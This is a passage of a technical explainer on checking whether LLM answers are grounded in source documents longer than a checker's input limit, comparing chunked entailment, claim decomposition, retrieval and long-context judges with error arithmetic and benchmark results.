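# Checking whether text is grounded in sources longer than the checker can read

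## The input limit and the four ways of working within it

A grounding checker is a model, or a chain of models, that decides whether a given source supports the statements in a text. Companies use such checkers mostly on the output of large language models. For example, when an assistant answers a question about a policy, a medical report or a contract, the checker compares the answer with the document before the customer gets it. This is routine for a one-page document, but when the document is longer than the checker can read, the system's builder must decide which parts to give the checker and how to combine its partial verdicts.

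### Grounding and the three findings

A grounding check compares a statement only with the supplied documents, so a true statement can fail. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach and gives the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. Plans differ and change, so the answer has to come from the company's documentation, not from what a language model may have memorised. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* also counts any new information in a response as ungrounded.

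A claim is one statement being checked, either a sentence of the answer or a smaller unit taken from it. The source can support a claim, contradict it, or do neither. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024) illustrate the two kinds of failure in *On A Scale From 1 to 5* with a travel booking that cost 1,078.84 Canadian dollars. A summary that puts the charge at 899.50 contradicts the source. A summary that gives the right amount but adds that it is about the price of a new iPhone 14 includes a claim that the booking record neither supports nor contradicts. A claim also fails if the source supports only part of it. In an example from Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, a sentence that names Google's founders correctly but dates the founding to 1975 is ungrounded as a whole.

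Many checkers give the single verdict "unsupported" both to claims the source contradicts and to claims that are not in it. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) does so because contradictions are rare in its test data. The distinction is worth keeping for long sources, because one passage can be enough to establish a contradiction, but a checker has to read the entire source to establish that a claim is not in it. With or without this distinction, a checker can pass an unsupported claim (a false acceptance) or reject a supported one (a false alarm).

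Many dedicated checkers are built on an entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model. It takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns the probabilities, which add up to one, that the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral toward it. In a grounding check, the source is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. These models are small. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) use one with 435 million parameters, which fits in under a gigabyte of graphics memory and scores a pair of texts in a single pass, without generating text. If it returns "neutral" for every part of the source, they treat the claim as unsupported rather than contradicted.

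### Where input limits come from

The input limit is the largest number of tokens (words or parts of words) that a checker accepts at once. The premise and hypothesis together must fit within it. For HHEM 1.0, an open checker from Vectara, the limit is 512 tokens, or fewer than 400 English words.

The input limit comes partly from how these models represent word order. Attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw on the others, carries no information about order by itself, so designers add a position encoding. Many older encoders (models that read and classify text but do not write it) learned a separate code for each position up to 512 and have none for later positions. Newer encoders use rotary encodings, which turn the distance between two tokens into an angle and have no built-in limit. However, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fast and Faithful* that an encoder can behave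 unstably beyond the longest position in its training.

Longer inputs also require more computation. Full attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the input quadruples the comparisons, and 100,000 tokens need about 38,000 times as many as 512 tokens. Designers can reduce this growth but not eliminate it. When Liu and colleagues timed their encoder, tripling the input from 8,000 to 24,000 tokens raised the time per sample from 10.9 to 63 milliseconds, nearly sixfold.

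Input limits have risen. KRLabsOrg's *LettuceDetect*, a newer encoder checker, has a limit of 8,192 tokens, according to its model card. Bespoke Labs says that documents need to be split for its larger checker, *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, only if they exceed 32,000 tokens, although a different chunk size may work better.

The commercial services set their limits in characters, and an English token is about four characters long. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists a limit of 55,000 characters of source per call and 7,500 for the text and the query, for a feature still in preview. AWS allows 100,000 characters of source, 1,000 of query and 5,000 of response, and the higher of its two service tiers does not raise these limits. Google Cloud accepts up to 200 "facts", its word for source passages, of up to 10,000 characters each, or two million characters in all, but it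 advises customers to split a very large fact into smaller ones.

| Checker | Limit on the source | Pieces for a 100,000-token source |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM 1.0 | 512 tokens, shared with the claim | over 200 |
| LettuceDetect | 8,192 tokens, shared with the answer | about 13 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 32,000 tokens | 4 |
| Azure | 55,000 characters (about 14,000 tokens) | about 8 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 100,000 characters (about 25,000 tokens) | about 4 |
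| Google Cloud | 200 passages of 10,000 characters (about 2,500 tokens each) | about 40, in one call |

Real documents exceed most of these limits. Liu and colleagues put contracts at 15,000 to 30,000 tokens, clinical trial reports at 20,000 to 50,000, and some regulatory filings at over 100,000. A 100,000-word novel is roughly 130,000 tokens. Even a short contract is too long for an 8,000-token encoder, a long contract is too long for a single call to Azure or Amazon, and a long trial report is too long for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B.

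### Accepting a text and reading it

The length a model reads reliably can be much shorter than its input limit. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares two later versions of HHEM that both take input of any length, and attributes the open version's weakness on long input to its base model, which Google pre-trained mostly on short texts. In *Token indices sequence length is longer than the specified maximum sequence length*, ytangccc, a user of the open version, reported a warning that 624 tokens exceeded a maximum of 512. The model still returned a score, and Vectara told the user not to worry because the warning was left over from the base model. This reply confirms that the model can run on 624 tokens, but not that it scores text of that length well.

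Liu and colleagues measured the gap more directly. They extended an encoder to 32,000 tokens and tested whether it could fill in a hidden word from an earlier mention in the same text. It did so reliably when the two were up to about 2,000 tokens apart, but struggled from about 4,000. The task is artificial, but a contract clause can easily be more than 4,000 tokens from the definition it depends on.

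A checker's actual input limit may be lower than the documented one. J C (2025), in *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*, found that Azure's service gave a valid verdict on a text of 750 characters but a wrong one at 751, although the documented maximum was 7,500. A moderator on Microsoft's external staff confirmed the bug in April 2025.

Software differs in how it handles a source that is too long. Azure returned an error, according to the 2024 version of Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*. Other software truncates the input, dropping whatever lies beyond the limit and scoring the rest with no visible sign that text is missing. Jing and colleagues report that HHEM 1.0's default truncation starts at the end of the input, where the claim is, so the checker can end up scoring a source with only part of the claim, or none of it. This can happen even with short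 documents. The customer-service transcripts in one of their datasets average 501 tokens and the summaries 143, which together exceed the 512-token limit. The effect depends on how the user joins the two texts. Vectara's instructions for its web demonstration call for a single string with the source first, so truncating it from the end removes the claim before any of the source.

Even when truncation leaves the claim intact, it removes evidence. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the claim is that a contract permits termination with 30 days' notice, and the relevant clause is deep in the file. A checker with a short window never receives that clause, so it cannot judge whether the claim is supported.

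### A contract and an answer with four claims

The same example illustrates all the methods. An assistant's answer makes four claims about a 100,000-token service contract, which is longer than most because it includes schedules and amendments.

| Claim in the answer | What the contract contains | Correct finding |
|---|---|---|
| Payment claim: "The customer must pay invoices within 45 days." | One clause, at token 30,000, sets the 45 days. | Supported |
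| Weekend claim: "The supplier must respond to a critical fault within four hours, weekends included." | A clause at token 64,000 requires a response within "four Service Hours". A definition at token 2,000 makes every hour of the week a Service Hour. | Supported |
| Subcontracting claim: "The supplier may hire subcontractors without the customer's consent." | A clause at token 41,000 allows this. An amendment at token 97,000 requires written consent for every subcontractor. | Contradicted |
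| Arbitration claim: "The contract never mentions arbitration." | The word and the idea are absent throughout. | Supported |

The weekend claim rests on joint evidence, meaning support that exists only when two or more passages are read together. Only the contract as a whole supports the arbitration claim, though a single sentence would be enough to refute it if it were false.

Truncation affects these claims differently. A checker that keeps the first 8,000 tokens has the definition of Service Hours and little else of use, so it wrongly rejects the payment and weekend claims. It correctly rejects the subcontracting claim, but only because both relevant passages are missing. With the first 50,000 tokens, it correctly accepts the payment claim but now wrongly accepts the subcontracting claim, because the window includes the original clause but not the amendment.

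### The four approaches

Chunked entailment cuts the source into chunks short enough for the checker and scores the claim against each one with an entailment model. An aggregation rule then combines the scores into one verdict. A common choice is the max rule, which gives the claim the score of its best-supporting chunk. Jing and colleagues used it to get HHEM 1.0 past its input limit, sliding a window along the source with an overlap of 32 tokens, slightly more than an average sentence. This method suits the payment claim, because one chunk holds the clause and the other chunks can't lower the score. The weekend claim fails because the clause and the definition fall into different chunks, and neither is enough by itself. The subcontracting claim passes because the old clause supports it, unless the rule also gives weight to contradictions, as the one in Oukelmoun and colleagues does. The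 result for the arbitration claim depends on how the model interprets "the contract". If the model takes it to mean the current chunk, almost any chunk supports the claim, and the max rule would accept it even if another chunk required arbitration. If the model treats a chunk that doesn't mention arbitration as neutral, the method rejects a true claim.

Chunk size is also a choice. Oukelmoun and colleagues split each source at five scales, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which limits the checker to 31 chunks per claim however long the document is. They designed this with news articles of 700 to 800 words as their main test. A sixteenth of the example contract is 6,250 tokens, twelve times what HHEM 1.0 accepts, so when the number of chunks is fixed, the chunks of a long document can still exceed the input limit.

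In claim decomposition, a language model splits each sentence of the answer into small claims that a checker can judge separately, so that several true details don't mask a false one. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which biographies of 110 to 150 words broke down into 26 to 41 claims. Splitting the answer doesn't shorten the source, so it has to be combined with one of the other methods, and it multiplies the number of comparisons they require. Checking 30 claims against 200 chunks takes 6,000 comparisons. In the example, splitting would separate the payment claim from anything else the assistant had put in the same sentence. It might divide the weekend claim into a four-hour deadline and the statement that the deadline runs through weekends, but checking the second part would still require both the clause and the definition. The subcontracting claim is already a single statement,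 and splitting doesn't help the checker find the amendment. Splitting doesn't help with the arbitration claim either, and the main danger there is that the splitting model drops the "never". For this reason, Yu and colleagues instruct their model to preserve negations, quantities and dates.

In retrieve-then-verify, a search step first selects the few passages most relevant to a claim, and the checker reads only those. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a typical version, which cuts documents into chunks of 15 sentences and picks five by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and then re-ranking the candidates with a second model. An entailment model accepts the claims it finds supported with a confidence above 0.99, and a large language model judges the rest. Five chunks hold 75 sentences, perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 of the contract's 100,000 tokens.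 The payment clause should be among them. For the weekend claim, the search will probably find the clause on faults, but the definition of Service Hours doesn't mention faults and may rank too low. Even if the search returns both, the checker has to read them together, and this version looks for a single chunk that is sufficient by itself. The subcontracting claim depends on whether the amendment is among the five chunks, which is likely if it repeats the subject but unlikely if it only replaces two words in a numbered clause. The search is good at finding a mention of arbitration if there is one. If there is none, it returns five passages about courts and disputes, and the lack of a mention in those passages proves little about the other 97 per cent of the text.

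A long-context judge is a large language model that receives the whole source and judges whether it supports the text. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark built on summaries of novels, distinguishes judges that answer yes or no directly from judges that reason step by step first. Of the four approaches, only this one gives the model everything relevant to all four claims at once: the clause with its definition, the clause with its amendment, and the full text, which never mentions arbitration. Whether the model then connects two passages 62,000 tokens apart, or notices one amendment near the end, again depends on how much text it can read reliably. This approach is also slow and expensive, too much so for interactive services according to Liu and colleagues.

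Builders often combine the approaches. Yu and colleagues split the answer into claims, check each one against overlapping chunks, and then have a judge re-read the entire context with the chunk verdict as a hint. Their worked example has the same structure as the weekend claim. An answer promises verified new users a single seven-day extension of a free trial, and it takes three sentences of the policy to support this. One limits the extension to the free-trial plan, another limits it to new users with verified identity, and the last sets the seven days. No two-sentence chunk contains all three, so every chunk is marked "not in context". The verdict changes to "entailed" only when the judge reads the whole policy.

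## What can be derived about combining partial verdicts

Some strengths and weaknesses of the four approaches follow from arithmetic and logic, whichever model does the checking. A checker that reads a source in pieces makes many judgements, and the aggregation rule determines how their errors combine.

### False acceptance under the max rule

Take a claim that the source doesn't support, and suppose the checker wrongly finds support in any one chunk with probability p. Under the max rule, the claim passes if at least one of the m chunks appears to support it. If the errors are independent, the checker gets all m chunks right with probability (1 − p)^m, so the false acceptance rate is

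1 − (1 − p)^m

If errors are independent and p = 0.02, the chance of at least one false positive is 18% for 10 chunks and 87% for 100. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. Keeping that chance to 5% for 100 chunks requires a p of about 0.0005, or one error in 2,000 chunks. To be 95% confident that a checker is this good, a builder would need to run about 6,000 test pairs without a single error.

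Under the max rule, mistaken acceptances on other chunks can only raise accuracy on supported claims. If the checker recognises the one chunk that contains the evidence 90% of the time, it accepts at least 90% of supported claims. The table combines the effects on supported and unsupported claims. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two kinds of claim, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Chunks | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Balanced accuracy |
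|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2% | 0.94 |
| 10 | 92% | 18% | 0.87 |
| 100 | 99% | 87% | 0.56 |
| 286 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.50 |

The last row shows the example contract, cut into chunks of 350 tokens. For a document as long as this contract, the checker accepts almost everything. A higher threshold would lower p, but it would also lower the 90%, and the right threshold depends on m. A threshold tuned on short documents is therefore too lenient for long ones.

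All of this assumes that errors are independent and that p is the same for every chunk, but neither is true in practice. Unrelated chunks are rarely mistaken for support. A clause on late-payment interest might look like support for a claim about payment deadlines, but a clause on data protection is unlikely to. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, found that a model accepted invalid statements in 65 to 88% of cases when it had plausible related passages, but in at most 10% when it had irrelevant text instead. Even passages on a shared subject can be fairly safe. In *Verification Without Sufficiency*, Kumar (2026) found that an entailment model gave an average support probability of 0.015 to paragraphs from the right Wikipedia article other than the one with the answer. That average implies that at most 3% of the paragraphs scored 0.5 or higher, but it can't show whether the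 share is as low as the 0.05% that a long document requires.

Errors on similar chunks are also correlated. Contracts repeat their wording in the main text, the schedules and the amendments, so a model that misreads one copy will probably misread the others.

Suppose that 10 of 100 chunks are related to the claim and have p = 0.2, while the other 90 have p = 0. The average is still 0.02. If the checker's errors on the 10 related chunks are independent, the false acceptance rate is 89%, slightly worse than the formula's 87%. If the errors always occur together, it is 20%. However the errors are correlated, the rate can't be lower than the highest error rate for any one chunk or higher than the sum of all the error rates. The formula therefore usually overestimates the rate, and does so by more if the builder measured p on pairs of claims and passages about the same subject and then applied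 it to every chunk in the source. The number of related chunks matters more than the length of the source. Adding 50 pages of unrelated schedules to a contract should barely raise the rate. The rate for a novel, where the same characters appear on nearly every page, should be closer to the formula's.

### Contradictions and whole answers

The opposite problem arises when one contradicting chunk is enough to reject a claim, as in the rule Yu and colleagues apply to their chunk verdicts. If each of m chunks wrongly appears to contradict a supported claim with probability c, the checker rejects the claim with probability 1 − (1 − c)^m. With c = 0.02 and 100 chunks, this is again 87%, however clear the supporting clause is.

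Chunking itself produces such errors. The contract might also require the supplier to pay its subcontractors within 30 days. If a chunk boundary cuts off the sentence that identifies who is paying, this deadline seems to contradict the customer's 45 days. Oukelmoun and colleagues report that the main bottleneck in their pipeline is pronouns separated from their antecedents, which lead to false contradictions. Their rule is milder because it subtracts the strongest contradiction score from the strongest support score, so a false contradiction prevails only if it outscores the real evidence.

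Letting contradictions win reduces false acceptance, but partly because false signs of contradiction block claims whether or not they are supported. An unsupported claim is now accepted only if there is at least one false sign of support and no false sign of contradiction. With both error rates at 0.02, that happens 15% of the time at 10 chunks and 12% at 100. But at 100 chunks, a checker that accepted nearly every claim without this rule now accepts at most 14% of the supported ones.

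Errors grow in the same way when claims are combined into a verdict on the answer. Most systems pass an answer only if every claim passes. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, writes the combined rule as a formula, which in terms of support is

support for the answer = min over sentences of (max over passages of P(passage entails sentence))

A sentence gets the score of the passage that best supports it, and the answer gets the lowest of its sentences' scores. If an answer contains n supported claims, each with a false alarm rate of a, and errors are independent, the checker wrongly flags the answer with probability 1 − (1 − a)^n. For 20 claims and a = 0.05, that is 64%. Reducing it to 5% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.26% per claim. Here too, dependence between errors helps. If six claims all rely on one clause that the checker misreads, they fail together, and the effect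 on the answer is the same as if only one had failed.

Taking the maximum over chunks raises an answer's chance of passing and taking the minimum over claims lowers it, which can hide a checker's decline on longer documents. For answers with 20 claims and a source with 10 chunks, the checker from the table passes 18% of fully supported answers and 3.5% of answers with one unsupported claim. With 100 chunks, it passes 76% and 67%. A builder who looks only at how often good answers pass would conclude that the checker works better on long documents, although it barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones there.

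### Joint evidence

The errors so far come from a model misjudging a chunk. With joint evidence, the max rule fails even if the model judges every chunk correctly. Liu and Zhao prove this for memories that AI agents distil from past conversations, but the argument applies to any source. Suppose two passages support a claim together but not alone. The checker scores each passage separately and accepts the claim only if the highest score exceeds a threshold. If every passage scores below the threshold, the checker rejects a valid claim.

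The proposition assumes low scores for single passages, which is realistic. When Kumar tested questions that need two paragraphs, one of the paragraphs alone got an average support probability of 0.10, and the pair got 0.56. A model could give the single passage a high score, but this leads to a different error. Suppose two contracts differ only in the definition of Service Hours, which covers every hour of the week in one and only weekday office hours in the other. The clause on critical faults has the same words in both, so a checker that reads it in isolation gives it the same score in both. If that score is high enough for the weekend claim to pass under the first contract, the claim also passes under the second, where it is false. If the high score comes from the definition instead, the same argument applies to two contracts that differ only in the fault clause. Under the max rule, any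 model will therefore either reject the claim when the two passages together support it or accept it under a contract where it is false.

Liu and Zhao note that the result doesn't apply to a checker that scores several passages jointly, to chunks large enough to contain both passages, or to rules other than the maximum. It also isn't an objection to single scores as such, since a judge that reads everything can return one number and be right. A rule that adds scores could give the clause and the definition half credit each, but a contract that states the fault clause twice would earn the same total even if it lacked the definition.

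Scoring passages in pairs is the obvious repair, but it takes many checks. The contract's 286 chunks form 40,755 pairs, and a claim that needs three passages would require checking 3.9 million combinations. Kumar reduces the number of checks by pairing the search's top-ranked passage with each of the others. For five retrieved passages, this takes 4 checks instead of 10, but it works only if the top-ranked passage is one of those needed.

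In a related result, Liu and Zhao show that if two different claims look the same after some processing step, no later step can distinguish them. For example, claim decomposition splits "The fee rose because the customer paid late" and "The customer paid late because the fee rose" into the same two facts. If the splitting model drops the "because", even a perfect checker gives both sentences the same verdict.

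### What retrieval gains and loses

Retrieve-then-verify keeps the number of comparisons from growing with source length. If the system retrieves five passages per claim, it makes five checks per claim whether the source has 10,000 tokens or a million, although it still has to index the whole text once. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* justifies this design by arguing that checking claims against every full document is too costly and too sensitive to noise.

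When a search selects the passages the checker reads, the checker can accept a supported claim only if the search finds its evidence. Let r be the retrieval recall, here the share of supported claims for which the search finds sufficient evidence, and s the probability that the checker recognises that evidence. The checker then accepts a share rs of the supported claims, which can't exceed r. With a recall of 0.8, even a perfect checker rejects one supported claim in five.

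The bound covers only claims accepted on sufficient evidence. If the checker also accepts claims on insufficient evidence with probability f, the total is rs + (1 − r)f. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes such a case, a setup that was accurate on FEVER, a benchmark of claims about Wikipedia, although it recovered complete evidence for eleven fewer claims. A grounding checker that accepts claims on insufficient evidence will pass some additional supported claims, but it will also pass unsupported ones, because the evidence for those is always insufficient.

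The bound also doesn't show how far below it a system falls. On parts of *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews of scientific papers, perfect retrieval improved accuracy by only a point or two, so the remaining errors there came mostly from judgement.

Joint evidence lowers recall, because the search has to find every passage. If it finds each one 90% of the time, independently, it finds both of two passages 81% of the time and all three of three 73% of the time. The usual averages can hide this problem. For the weekend claim, a search that always finds the fault clause but never the definition recovers half of the passages but never the complete evidence. For this reason, *More Context, Same Budget* (2026) counts a retrieval as successful only if it contains the entire annotated set of supporting passages. Each page added to the source also adds passages that compete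 for the same five places.

Retrieval reduces false acceptance, but by less than a uniform error rate would suggest. At p = 0.02 for every chunk, checking five passages gives a false acceptance rate of 10%, against 87% for 100 chunks. But the search picks the passages most similar to the claim, which are the most likely to mislead the checker. In the earlier example with 10 related chunks at p = 0.2, checking five of them still gives 67%, against 89% for all 100 chunks. Most of the chunks the search leaves out were harmless anyway, and some may be needed to refute the claim, like the amendment on subcontractors.

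### Absence and counts

The claim that the contract never mentions arbitration is different because no single passage can support it. According to *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026), not finding something justifies a "no" only if the evidence is complete and covers the full scope of the question. One of the paper's examples is whether any paper at a conference, in any track, has a certain phrase in its title. The official index of all titles can settle this, but the top 20 results of a keyword search can't, and neither can a complete index of the main track alone.

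Five retrieved passages don't meet the condition for a contract of 286 chunks. Suppose two contracts yield the same five passages, but only one has an arbitration clause elsewhere. The checker receives identical input for both, so it must be wrong about one. A good search makes this unlikely because it would probably find the clause, but then the evidence for absence is the reliability of the search, not the content of the five passages. An exact text search of the whole contract can establish that the word "arbitration" is absent, but it can't rule out a clause that sends disputes to "a sole expert whose decision binds both parties". Retrieval recall isn't defined for claims that something is absent. *Peerify* reports recall only for claims drawn from a known passage, and notes that a claim like "no ablation is reported" has no supporting passage anywhere in the paper.

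A single chunk can't establish absence either, so the system has to invert the max rule by checking each chunk for arbitration and accepting the claim only if it finds none. This covers the whole contract, but errors again grow with the number of chunks, this time as false alarms. If the model wrongly detects arbitration in 2% of chunks, it rejects the true claim 87% of the time at 100 chunks.

Models often ignore the condition on scope. Min and colleagues built 2,500 pairs of test cases in which the question and facts were the same and only the coverage of the evidence differed. Without special instructions, three fairly small models concluded that something was absent in 37%, 41% and 76% of the cases where the evidence was incomplete. Stating the rule in the prompt reduced these rates to 27%, 13% and 45%. Other prompts mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing another. When one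 of the models reviewed its own answer, it wrongly concluded absence in only 9% of the cases with incomplete evidence, but it also failed to conclude absence in 42% of the cases with complete evidence. The models did worst when the text only implied that its coverage was partial, and were right in at most 28% of those cases. A checker that receives five excerpts with no indication of what is missing faces much the same problem.

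Counts combine the two difficulties. "The contract gives the customer three rights to terminate" means that there are at least three, which takes joint evidence if they are in different clauses, and that there are no more, which is a claim of absence. Comparisons such as "the longest notice period is 90 days" also depend on every relevant passage. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (Koshorek, Granot and colleagues, 2025) notes that a search that returns K passages can't fully answer a question that draws on more than K sources. Its method instead extracts a record from every document into a database and queries it. That gives complete coverage, but if each record has a 98% chance of being right, a count over 30 records has only a 55% chance of resting on 30 correct ones. Adding up counts from separate chunks may count the same right twice, because it can appear in a clause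 and again in a schedule. The method in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) therefore has a separate step that matches items across batches of chunks and removes duplicates.

### What it costs to check the contract

Suppose the assistant's answer makes 20 claims about the 100,000-token contract. A realistic chunk size is 350 tokens, roughly what AlignScore uses. *VeriTrail* (2025) compares AlignScore, an entailment method, with retrieval and with full reading. The table counts only source tokens, not those in the claims or instructions. Its last column gives the number of token pairs that full attention compares.

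| Method | Checks | Source tokens read | Token pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chunk | 5,720 | 2 million | 0.7 billion |
| Every pair of chunks | 815,100 | 571 million | 400 billion |
| Five retrieved passages per claim | 100 | 35,000, plus 100,000 once for the index | 0.01 billion, plus the index |
| One full reading for all claims | 1 | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| One full reading per claim | 20 | 2 million | 200 billion |

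Retrieval takes by far the least computation. Checking chunks takes 5,720 checks and full reading takes only one, but the difference in computation is much smaller. Checking every chunk for 20 claims means processing 20 times as much text as one full reading, but the entailment model that Oukelmoun and colleagues use is nearly 20 times smaller than a language model with eight billion parameters. The two methods therefore need about the same amount of computation before attention is included. Attention adds more computation to the full reading than to the chunk checks. If a larger language model does the full reading, checking chunks takes clearly less computation.

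Checking 20 claims against the full contract needn't take 20 times as much computation as checking one. If the contract comes first in the prompt, the system can store the model's intermediate results for it and reuse them for each claim. Oukelmoun and colleagues mention this kind of caching but leave open whether their chunked method would still be faster in practice. Putting all 20 claims in one prompt saves more computation, but the judge then has to handle all of them at once.

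### Predictions that experiments can test

If the arithmetic is right, false acceptance under the max rule should rise with the number of chunks, and much faster when the added text is about the same subject than when it is unrelated. A rule that rejects text on a single contradiction should instead produce more false alarms as chunks are added. Longer answers should fail more often even when every claim is supported.

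Claims that depend on evidence from several passages combined should fail when the checker scores each passage separately and pass when it sees the right passages together. Adding the same amount of irrelevant text should not help. Retrieval can be tested by replacing the search results with the correct passages. Supported claims that the system had rejected should then pass, and if any still fail, the error is in the checker's judgement. This test doesn't work for claims that something is absent from the source, because there are no correct passages to supply.

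No comparable prediction can be derived for long-context judges, because the arithmetic does not determine how often a judge will overlook a passage it has been given. That error rate has to be measured at several input lengths.

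## Human-labelled benchmarks: entailment models that read in chunks

Early attempts to use entailment models as grounding checkers failed. One such model was right only 52% of the time when classifying whether news summaries agreed with their articles, barely better than chance. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SUMMAC*, traced the problem to length. Entailment models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences, but researchers had been giving them whole articles and summaries. In pilot experiments, the models stopped working on documents of 50 sentences or more. Later checkers all split the source into chunks, but they differ in chunk size, training data and how they combine the chunks' scores.

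### SummaC and AlignScore

SummaC pairs every source sentence with every summary sentence, runs the entailment model on each pair, and puts the support probabilities in a matrix. Laban and colleagues give an example with four article sentences and three summary sentences.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
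| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler version, SummaC-ZS, applies the max rule to each column and then averages over the N summary sentences:

score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ P(source sentence i supports summary sentence j)

The column maxima are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scores 0.67. Without its unsupported last sentence it would score 0.985. An entailment model given the same article and summary as one pair missed the error, assigning a 0.91 probability of support.

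The other version, SummaC-Conv, replaces the maximum with a small learned layer. It sorts each column's scores into 50 equal bins, counts the scores in each bin, and turns the counts into one number using weights learned from 10,000 synthetic examples. Laban and colleagues added it because a maximum depends on a single extreme score, which may be wrong. This dependence also makes false acceptance grow with the number of chunks. On their benchmark of six news-summary datasets, SummaC-Conv reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, against 72.1% for SummaC-ZS and 61.3% for an entailment model that read the whole article and summary at once.

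The learned layer has its own problem with long sources. The bins hold counts rather than shares, so every irrelevant sentence adds one to a low bin. The articles used to time the system average 33 sentences. The 100,000-token contract has perhaps 4,000, which would multiply the influence of the low bins about a hundredfold, far beyond anything in the training data. Even on short documents, the layer's benefit depended on how the threshold was set. *MiniCheck* compared the two versions on ten other datasets. With one fixed threshold, SummaC-Conv scored 62.1% and SummaC-ZS 67.9%. With a threshold tuned for each dataset, SummaC-Conv was slightly ahead again, at 71.3% against 70.4%.

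AlignScore (2023) keeps the maximum and the mean but uses larger chunks. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and the answer into sentences, gives each sentence the score of its best chunk, and averages the sentence scores. *MiniCheck* describes the same procedure, but adds that the source is cut at sentence boundaries and that the 350 "tokens" are words separated by spaces, or about 400 of the model's own tokens. The model is an encoder with 355 million parameters, trained on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of task, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase detection.

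Averaging sentence scores is reasonable for a three-sentence summary, but in a long answer it hides errors. If 19 sentences score 0.98 and one invented sentence scores 0.04, the answer averages 0.93. A threshold strict enough to reject that answer would also reject a sound one whose sentences all score 0.92.

### SCALE and Luna

Lattimer, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents*, objected to single-sentence chunks on two grounds: they separate sentences that support a claim only together, and they require too many model runs. Their system, SCALE, uses chunks of 512 tokens. In place of a classifier it has Flan-T5, a general language model from Google. The prompt contains the chunk and asks whether it implies the sentence, yes or no. SCALE then compares the scores the model gives to the two possible answers:

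P(chunk supports sentence) = exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no))

The max rule then combines the chunks.

To test this on longer sources, Lattimer and colleagues built ScreenEval from 52 television scripts averaging 6,073 tokens and 309 utterances. People, GPT-4 and an older summarisation model wrote the summaries, and three annotators judged whether each summary sentence was supported. All three agreed 61% of the time. The study measured checkers by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen supported sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. On a scale of 0 to 100, guessing gives 50.

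| System | How it reads the script | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE, large version | Chunks of 512 tokens | 76.1 |
| QAFactEval | Generates questions from the summary and answers them from the source | 73.5 |
| SummaC-Conv | Single sentences | 50.9 |
| seNtLI | Single sentences | 42.2 |

The two systems that read sentence by sentence did no better than guessing, although their designers intended them for longer documents. SCALE's narrow lead over QAFactEval is less conclusive. The statistics for ScreenEval list 624 summary sentences, but only 168 as consistent and 58 as inconsistent. If those 226 are the whole labelled set, an AUC of 76 has a margin of error of about six points either way. SCALE was also six times faster than QAFactEval. GPT-4, which read each script whole, was more accurate than the larger SCALE-XL. It scored 78.0 against 73.9 on a different measure, even though SCALE-XL's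 score used the best possible threshold.

SCALE's other main benchmark, TRUE, is a weak test of chunking because most of its examples have fewer than 512 tokens. SCALE usually had only one chunk to score.

Luna reduces the size of the claim instead of enlarging the chunk. Belyi, Friel and colleagues (2024), in *Luna*, trained an encoder with 440 million parameters to estimate separately, for every token of the answer, whether the source supports it. Each window holds a stretch of the source together with the full question and the full answer. With an input limit of L tokens, a question of Q tokens and an answer of R tokens, a window has room for L − Q − R tokens of source. Luna combines the windows in two steps:

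support for token j = the highest probability for token j in any window

support for the answer = the lowest support for any token

In one of the paper's examples, an answer states that Washington, D.C. is the US capital and was founded in 1791. One window supports only the first part, and another supports only the date. A checker that scores the whole sentence in each window finds no window that supports all of it, so it wrongly flags the sentence as unsupported. Luna accepts the sentence because each token is supported in at least one window.

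The minimum also avoids the problem with averaging, since one unsupported word lowers the whole answer's score. However, taking the maximum separately for each token discards the information about which tokens were supported by the same window. If the contract also gives the supplier 30 days to pay subcontractors, an answer that gives the customer 30 days could find support for "the customer must pay" in one window and for "within 30 days" in the other. The model receives the full answer with each window, so it can learn to give the "30" a low score when the window's 30 days apply to someone else, but the formula doesn't prevent the mistake.

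Belyi and colleagues chose windows of 512 tokens for speed rather than accuracy. With 150 tokens for the question and answer, each window has 362 left for the source, and the contract fills 277 windows.

### What MiniCheck learned from

MiniCheck works much like AlignScore, but its training data is designed to teach the model to combine sentences. Tang and colleagues had a language model split a human-written claim into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when read together, and worked them into a short document. The researchers then removed one sentence of a pair to get a nearly identical document that no longer supports the claim. In one example, the claim is that a stadium holds 3,000 people. The document says that the stadium used to hold 1,500 spectators and that a renovation doubled its capacity, so the claim is supported only if both statements are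 present.

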